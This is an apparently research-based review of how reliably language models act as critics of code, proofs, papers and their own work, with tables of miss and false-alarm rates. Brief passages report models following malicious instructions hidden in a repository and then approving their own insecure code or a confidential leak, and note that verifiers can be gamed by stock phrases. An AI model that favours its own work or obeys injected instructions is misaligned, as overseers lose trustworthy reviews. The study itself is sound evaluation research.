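Mahmud's audit of explanations used two models from different companies as judges to compare each explanation with the actual defect. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations labelled as false claims and confirmed 48. These precautions were needed because both judges favoured explanations by models from their own company, in one case by up to 9 percentage points.

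In one buggy module, a reset could take effect at any moment, although the specification required every change to wait for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the module, but they flagged a legal construct as an error and did not flag the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the construct but also failed to flag the reset, so it passed the module, its only miss in the benchmark. A count of misses therefore ranks GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 above Gemini on this module, even though their objection was wrong.

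### Python functions

Critics reject correct software as well as correct hardware. Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 Python tasks, each in a correct and a buggy version, and tried three prompts. The simplest prompt asked only whether the function met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for both an explanation and a corrected function. The table below gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate in each cell for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

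| Critic | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 58.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |

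All five models are older than the best critics on Mahmud's benchmark, so a current model would probably do better. But false alarms are again far more common than misses, and the fullest prompt made this imbalance worse for every model. On MBPP's short Python problems, that prompt cut GPT-4o's misses from 19 to almost none and raised its false alarms from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, on a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions. If 5% of functions were buggy, the ratio would be about 270 to 1.

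These results seem to conflict with Mahmud's, since asking for reasons helped the hardware critics but hurt the Python critics. The order of the output explains part of the difference. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, and Mahmud's tracing instruction didn't help in that order either. But the order doesn't explain why GPT-4o's false-alarm rate more than doubled. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for explanations and fixes makes a model more likely to find fault, and they note that a prompt can imply review criteria it doesn't state.

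They also sorted the models' stated reasons for 4,190 false alarms. In 48%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the function would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that the task did not contain. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" in place of "at most"), and in 12%, it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Asking the critic for an input that breaks the code would make many of these objections quick to test.

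With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP functions and 26.2% of the correct HumanEval functions. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen count each benchmark's own solution as correct, but they acknowledge that a requirement can have another plausible reading under which that solution is wrong.

The explanations were also less reliable than the verdicts. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy function, its explanation matched the symptom of the bug in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but the type of bug in only 58% to 71%. Matching the symptom is easy because the symptom labels are as broad as "incorrect output". Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o usually rejected code that it defended in the explanation, while Gemini 2.0 Flash usually accepted code in which it had described a defect.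 A person who reads the explanation might notice the contradiction, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict would not detect it.

Jin and Chen tried to reverse unjustified rejections by running the code. When a critic rejected a function and proposed a fix, their system ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the system accepted the original. Averaged over the five models, the false-alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while miss rates mostly rose by less than 3 percentage points. However, part of the gain came from including the benchmarks' own tests, which define a correct answer, and a team that had such tests could run them on the original code without a critic.

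### Answers and proofs in mathematics

A critic can make mistakes even on what looks like its easiest task, comparing a final answer with a known one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score models' answers during training. In one of them, Cai and colleagues tested a language model verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The verifier passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If half of the answers were wrong, 29% of the answers it passed would be wrong.

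A program that compared answers by fixed rules did better on both measures, with no missed errors and a false-alarm rate of 10.4%. Such programs mostly fail when a correct answer has an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". They make more mistakes when answers vary in wording. Rule-based checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers to general-science questions, so a language model may still be the better choice for those.

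Some models that check answers lean towards rejecting them. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, missed 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were made by corrupting text, which may have made them easier to spot.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between problems and between the models being checked. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which had no reference answer, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Its recall fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. A miss rate measured on a weak model's mistakes could therefore greatly understate the miss rate on a strong model's.

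A proof is harder to check than an answer, because a single bad step can invalidate everything after it. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) had language models prove lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a theorem, from new research papers and then judge the proofs. In the first round, in September 2025, each model judged its own proofs, and mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs. They confirmed 83% of those GPT-5 had accepted, 80% of those DeepSeek-R1 had accepted and 67% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted.

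Between one in six and one in three accepted proofs were therefore wrong, but the miss rate was probably much lower. GPT-5 accepted 12.3% of its proofs. If 17% of those were wrong, about 2% of all its proofs were both faulty and accepted. If it rejected no correct proofs, about 90% of all its proofs were faulty, and its miss rate was 2.3%. If it rejected as many correct proofs as it accepted, its miss rate was 2.6%. So when most of the work is wrong, a critic can catch 97% of the faults even though one in six of the items it approves is faulty.

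The percentages are rough because the mathematicians reviewed only 10 to 20 proofs per model. For example, if the 67% came from 10 of 15 proofs, the 95% confidence interval would run from 38% to 88%.

Peyronnet and colleagues expect newer judges to be at least as reliable as earlier ones, but experts had not checked the later rounds by the time of publication, and the judges disagreed widely. In the April 2026 round, three models judged Gemini 3.1's proofs of 120 lemmas. Gemini 3.1 itself accepted 83, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 53 and GPT-5.5 accepted 37. Gemini 3.1's apparent success rate therefore ranged from 31% to 69%, depending on the judge. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on at least 46 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time.

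### Research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Some errors made a number in the abstract contradict the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers. An error counted as caught only if the review identified both its location and its nature.

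When asked simply to review the paper, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When also told to cross-check it, they found 22.2% and still missed 78%. The second figure probably overstates the models' ability, because the instruction told them to compare the abstract with the tables and the text with the figures, and many of the planted errors were in those places.

Detection varied by type of error. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. Neither Pixtral-Large nor Qwen2.5-VL found any of the reversed trends. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers when it received only the text, and Qwen2.5-VL found 1%. The models found fewer errors overall when they were given the figures. When they were not, half of their reviews still described the figures.

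The models' scores would not have helped an editor decide which papers to examine. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted papers 6.8, while both models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

Alharbi measured recall but not precision. Each review listed weaknesses, and nobody checked whether the ones unrelated to a planted error were real. A reviewer that objected to every sentence could score well on such a test. Newer models may miss far fewer errors, but that alone would not show that authors or editors could trust their objections.

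### Why critics lean towards accepting or rejecting

A critic's instructions affect whether it tends to miss errors or reject correct work. The code critics had to decide whether a function or module met a requirement, and any supposed defect was a reason to answer no. Alharbi's reviewers had to describe strengths and weaknesses and give a score, which a model can do without checking any numbers. The cross-checking instruction nearly doubled detection with the same models and papers.

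A critic's instructions also affect how many proofs it accepts. In LemmaBench's February 2026 round, GPT-5 accepted 106 of its own proofs of 358 lemmas when it judged each proof as a whole, but only 55 when it had to approve every step separately. Peyronnet and colleagues consider the stepwise method too strict, because the judge rejects small imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over many steps. If a critic wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will reject a correct ten-step proof with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

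A reference solution can shift the critic's judgments in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions for models to grade from 0 to 7. The errors included logical gaps, misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes. Each model graded the solutions with a reference solution and marking scheme, without them, or under both conditions. The table shows how far the models' average grades were above or below the human average.

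| Grader | With reference and marking scheme | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | +2.1 | −2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | −0.6 | −1.4 |

With the reference and marking scheme, 18 of the 20 graders gave marks that were too high on average. Without them, 11 of 14 gave marks that were too low. Nearly every solution contained an error, so a grade that is too high usually means the model gave credit for a flawed step, although these figures are not miss or false-alarm rates. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models used the marking scheme superficially and awarded most of the points on each line. The test design may also have raised the marks, because each flawed solution was an altered copy of a correct one and so looked much like the reference.

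The reference still improved the grading overall. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human graders reached 0.76. The best model reached 0.69 with the reference and 0.53 without it, even after averaging 16 attempts. As with Mahmud's critics, repeating the grading made the grades steadier but could not remove errors that a model made every time.

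Ospanov and colleagues reduced models' grading errors with MABGrader, a method that asks a model to defend each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates the defences, returning more often to the most promising grades. Kimi K2.5's average error fell from about 2 points too high to 0.2, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 1.4 to 0.3. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't help with a theorem that nobody has proved.

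Rule-based answer checkers also have a reference answer, but they mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because they accept only the forms that their rules cover. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a language model.

How often critics miss errors also depends on the kind of error. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, the "answer" was only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that might introduce some reasoning, which a person would reject at a glance. Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these on average, GPT-4o accepted 15%, and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, accepted 6%. Testing only ordinary wrong answers would not have revealed this weakness, but a generator that benefits from approval might find it.

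### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers often plant errors so that they know where each one is. Mahmud tested whether critics catch planted bugs as often as real ones. For 42 of the designs, the critics judged both a real bug from a language model and an automatic mutation, which changes one operator or value in correct code. Across 504 judgements of each kind, the twelve critics missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 mutations (1.8%). Without Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest critic, the other eleven missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutations, out of 462 of each.

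Mahmud suggests that a mutation stands out because it changes one visible detail, while a language model's bug is part of code written to look right. The false-alarm rate was about the same in both tests, at 22% and 21%, because both used the same correct modules. A test with planted bugs could therefore have estimated these critics' false-alarm rates fairly while making their miss rates look a third of what they were. The miss rates Jin and Chen report may be too low for the same reason, since their buggy functions also came from collections of known or injected faults.

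The way errors are planted also affects the results. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors in Olympiad solutions. The graders' agreement with the correct grades was 0.07 lower on the kappa scale for 48 solutions with errors planted by people than for 48 with errors planted by Claude. Alharbi's errors were in one respect easier to find than natural ones, because each contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. An author who believes a wrong result is likely to repeat it consistently, leaving no contradiction for a critic to find.

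Planted errors work well for comparisons. Alharbi could change the prompt while keeping the papers and errors fixed, and could count how many planted errors were missed in long documents even though nobody had fully catalogued their natural errors. If researchers also test the clean version of each item, they can measure false alarms. But they choose how many errors to plant, so the results can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in real work.

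A different weakness of natural errors is that someone has to establish that they are errors. Mahmud's benchmark originally had 120 pairs. In six of them, the "buggy" module had the same logic as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Three of them also made most critics appear to miss 30% to 50% of one generator's bugs. After Mahmud removed these pairs, nine of the twelve critics missed none of that generator's bugs.

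A "correct" label can also be wrong. In the final benchmark, all twelve critics rejected one module that was labelled correct. The module had passed the simulation test, but its output differed from the specification's truth table for one entry. These rejections appear as twelve false alarms in Mahmud's figures, although the critics had read the specification correctly.

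## Does a model catch its own errors, and do extra critics help?

A model can check its own answer without a second model or outside information. Several research groups reported in 2023 that models solved more problems this way. However, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the known solutions to decide when the model should stop revising. The model did not review an answer that was already right, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

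Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments without that help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | When known solutions decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
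| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Reviewing answers without the known solutions lowered accuracy in all four cases. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so its smaller drops may be due to chance. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

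Self-correction is harder for a good model because it makes few errors. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's first answers to the maths problems were wrong. Even a review that fixed all of these errors would lower accuracy if it also made more than 4.7% of the right answers wrong.

Some earlier gains from self-review came from poor first instructions. In one writing task, the review instructions explained the requirements more fully than the first instructions did, and the review raised the score from 53 to 61. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the first instructions, the first attempt scored 82 and the review lowered the score to 75.

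### Finding errors and fixing them

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, an early Google model, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically when it dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step.

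GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 53% of cases. It was judging another model's work, so its difficulty finding mistakes was not specific to self-critique. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When the researchers told a model where the first mistake was, its results improved on all five kinds of task.

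Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own mistakes on general tasks, and they identified the feedback step as the bottleneck. Self-correction worked when the feedback came from a reliable outside source, such as a program that ran the code, or when developers had trained the model on many examples of correction. It also worked on some tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check separately.

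### Self-critique in reasoning models

Developers now train models to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that self-correction may help or harm newer models to a different degree than it did the 2023 models. It also argues that a separate call to a model does not by itself make a critique outside evidence. Without new information, such as a test result, the critic draws another inference from much the same material.

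Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They estimated how much a critic would help if a generator kept producing answers until the critic accepted one. For example, if 70% of all answers are right and 80% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

The strongest reasoning models tested, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, but they were much more useful as critics of other families' answers. One likely reason is that they already check themselves while solving a problem, so a separate review mostly repeats that work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

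These models also tended to accept their own mistakes. In both Qwen families, training for reasoning made models miss a larger share of their own errors, though it made them better at judging other families' answers. The more closely a generator's solutions resembled the critic's own, the more wrong answers the critic accepted.

A stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder for it to see, because an error that survives a careful first attempt has already escaped the model's notice at least once. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study in which Li found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

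The 2023 finding therefore still holds in a milder form. Huang and colleagues found that self-critique made results worse, while Lu and colleagues found little gain from it in reasoning models. Their procedures differ, however. A critic that only accepts or rejects an answer cannot rewrite a correct one. Some evidence also suggests that models have information about their errors that they don't use. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an internal signal that predicted which errors a model could correct, and suggests that training for reasoning may teach models to act on it.

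### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, Tsui inserted the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and let the model continue. If the model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge could not be the cause.

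The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with simple mistakes, 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder maths problems with real errors from language models. Tsui measured how often each model still reached the right final answer, and defined the blind spot as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

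For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models. Reasoning models had a blind spot near zero, and some recovered slightly more often when the error was in their own reply.

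The 64.5% is a relative loss of accuracy on inserted errors. Han incorrectly describes it as the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a model's work to a fresh session may therefore reveal some errors it had overlooked, but the models still missed most of them in this test.

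Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly 12% of the time without the word and 87% with it, compared with 84% with reasoning mode on. But every item in this benchmark contains an error, so the result does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which was a common failure in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

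### Why the blind spot appears

Tsui's main explanation is that ordinary training examples rarely show an assistant correcting itself. In five common training datasets for non-reasoning models, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

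Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems. This suggests that it had learned a general habit of correction rather than new mathematical facts.

Tsui also compared the internal activations of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors, while random shifts of the same size generally did not. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works by a different mechanism.

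### Favouring one's own work

Tsui's benchmark tests whether a model corrects an error without being asked. A critic in use is usually asked explicitly for a judgement, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that asking does not remove the problem. They had models fix real software issues and then rate how likely their own patches were to be correct. They used tests to determine which patches worked.

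When the model rated patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in one reply. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias.

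The effect on a yes-or-no decision can be larger. In one test, models followed malicious instructions hidden in a repository and wrote insecure code. They were five times as likely to approve that code when they judged it as part of their own conversation. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when judging its own action.

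Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias depended much more on where the work appeared in the conversation, as in Tsui's experiments, and was strongest when the model had actually produced the work. When a model judged another model's patches in the same format, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A team that tests a self-reviewing agent only on other models' patches could therefore choose a cut-off that fails on the agent's own work.

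Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over an alternative. Khullar and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues, who linked it to GPT-4's ability to recognise its own text, and Wataoka and colleagues, who linked it to a preference for text that is predictable to the model. Self-preference can be justified if the model's own answer is better, but that can't explain self-attribution bias, because the work stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

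### What remains in a fresh context

When a model checks its own output in a fresh context, it no longer sees the conversation, but it still has the same knowledge and habits. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because some models make errors that any critic would find difficult. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on hard maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was lowest on errors in its own solutions. GPT-5's recall was also lowest on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to spot.

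*Verification Mirage* (2026) accounts for this difference. Six models judged their own and other models' wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context that did not name the author. After adjustment for how lenient each critic was and how difficult each generator's errors were, all six critics were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A critic that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% of its own at the lower figure and 68% at the higher one.

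### A fresh session or a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* adds reviews by other models to the experiment in Song's *Cross-Context Review*. It uses the same 30 items, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the same 150 planted errors. The experiment had ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions of each, and the table shows six of them. The reviewers in fresh sessions and the other models saw only the finished work.

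| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. Here it is averaged over sessions, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. The precision figures may all be too low, because when a reviewer found a real error that nobody had planted, it was counted as a false alarm.

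The fresh session's advantage over the same session, 28.6% against 27.1%, could easily be chance. Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Khullar and colleagues' results. The errors in this test were planted using separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no reasoning in favour of them. A fresh session may help more when the generator's own reasoning led to the mistake.

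Combining two reviews made a larger difference. A review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). Claude's first review alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them, so they tended to miss some of the same ones.

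The mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining different models. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be chance. The earlier figures of 56.7% for the mixed pair and 42.7% for two Claude reviews are also the best results from the available combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

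The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. An automatic matcher compared each finding with keywords from Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first fresh run were in English. GPT-5.4 ran inside an agent that could read files, and nobody recorded which directory it could access.

An audit of the records excluded a run of 30 same-session reviews because 92% of their findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the record files, so they might not have been genuine model output. It also excluded 14 failed calls, which the original scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing. The remaining same-model reviews have no raw output to check them against. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that a mixed pair finds more errors than two reviews by the generator, but little evidence that the difference between the models is the cause.

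The best pairing may also depend on the kind of work. A fresh session of Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but a lower one on technical documents (24.5% against 40.7%). Using a different model can also add new false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms from the other models came from gaps in their knowledge, most often flagging a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

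### Why misses do not multiply away

Suppose a team releases an output only if three critics all accept it, and each critic misses 20% of faulty outputs on average. If their misses are independent, $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of faulty outputs get through.

Now suppose that 15% of faulty outputs contain errors that no critic can see. Each critic must then miss about 5.9% of the rest to keep the average miss rate at 20%. The numbers below show how many of 1,000 faulty outputs get through.

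| | After one critic | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 15% invisible to all | 200 | 153 | 150 |

The two groups of critics get the same results when each critic is tested alone, but the second group lets through almost 19 times as many errors. Adding more critics with the same blind spot would not reduce the 150 errors that get through.

Han's analysis extends this to errors that are hard, but not impossible, to detect. Faulty outputs differ in how likely they are to get past the critic. The first gate removes mostly obvious errors, so the remaining ones are harder to catch and the next gate removes a smaller share of them. In one simulated case, half of the outputs are faulty, the average miss rate is 30%, and two verdicts on the same faulty output have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of accepted outputs would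 be faulty after five gates, but the actual figure is 4.7%. After ten gates, it is still 1.8%, about 3,000 times what it would be with independent verdicts.

If every gate misses some of the same errors, those errors limit how reliable the accepted outputs can become. Suppose every gate misses the same 15% of errors and none rejects a correct output. If 5% of outputs are faulty before checking, at least 0.8% of the accepted ones will be faulty. If 50% are faulty before checking, at least 13% of the accepted ones will be.

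A team can detect shared misses by collecting two independent verdicts on each of the generator's own errors. If $m$ is the average miss rate and $m_2$ is the share of faulty outputs that both verdicts miss, the correlation between misses is

$$\rho = \frac{m_2 - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

In the example, $m$ is 20%. Two independent verdicts would both miss 4% of the errors, giving a correlation of zero. With the shared blind spot, they both miss 15.3%, giving a correlation of 0.71. Measuring the size of the blind spot takes many more verdicts per error. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish errors the critic always missed from errors it missed 97% of the time, but 50 could. Han tested the method only on simulated data.

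### How much real judges share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

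$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, given each judge's error rate. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

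The answers to these items depended partly on interpretation, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Critics of code or proofs may share fewer errors. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the models chose the better of two responses. Grouping items by difficulty also explained only a small part of the lost accuracy on the main dataset.

Choosing critics from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Kohli also cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and others (2025, not the *HALLMARK* group), which found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60%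 of the time.

### The cost in false alarms

Requiring every critic to accept an output also increases false alarms, just as requiring approval of every step in a proof does. If each critic independently flags 10% of correct outputs, three critics will together flag 27% of them, and ten will flag 65%.

Extra gates can make accepted outputs less reliable. In another of Han's simulations, half of the outputs are faulty, and the critics on average miss 30% of faulty outputs and flag 33% of correct ones. The share of accepted outputs that are correct rises from 69% after one gate to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. Fewer correct outputs than faulty ones can pass nearly every gate in this simulation, so the later gates in a long series remove correct outputs faster.

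A team can avoid some of these false alarms by flagging an output only when at least two of three critics object. The table compares the options for 10,000 outputs, 5% of which contain errors. In this example, each critic misses 20% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs, and the false alarms are independent. As before, a review costs 1, blocking a correct output costs 5 and a missed error costs 50. Reviewers are always right, and running the critics costs nothing.

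| Critics | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged | Cost if flags block | Cost if people review flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 100 | 950 | 9,750 | 6,350 |
| Three independent, one objection enough | 4 | 2,575 | 13,070 | 3,270 |
| Three with the 15% blind spot, one objection enough | 75 | 2,575 | 16,630 | 6,750 |
| Three independent, two objections needed | 52 | 266 | 3,930 | 3,310 |
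| Three with the 15% blind spot, two objections needed | 79 | 266 | 5,290 | 4,650 |

If one objection is enough to block an output, adding two critics raises the cost even when their misses are independent, because they block about 1,600 more correct outputs. If people review the flagged outputs instead, adding two independent critics cuts the cost by almost half. If the critics have the shared blind spot, the extra reviews cost more than they save because they catch few additional errors.

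Requiring two objections before blocking looks better in both cases, but most of the saving depends on the critics raising false alarms on different outputs. If all three flagged the same 950 correct outputs and also had the 15% blind spot, blocking would cost about 8,710, only 11% less than with one critic.

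## How much worse are smaller critics?

A small critic costs less per check than a large one, and teams can often run one on their own computers. Developers usually measure a model's size by its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, so an 8B model has 8 billion of them. Size alone is a poor guide to a critic's accuracy. On Mahmud's hardware benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini raised slightly fewer false alarms than the larger GPT-4.1, and Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did best of all.

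A small critic may judge a weak generator's work well but miss most of a strong generator's errors. Training it for one narrow check can make it much better at that check, but not at others. A result from one of these situations is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Small critics that know the answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 critics of 0.6B to 14B parameters, none of them trained specifically to judge. The critics judged solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and a 32B version of Qwen2.5 to problems in maths, science and general reasoning. Each critic saw the problem, the solution and the known answer, and gave its verdict either immediately or after reasoning. The table shows how often critics from the Qwen3 family were right.

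| Critic | Immediate verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

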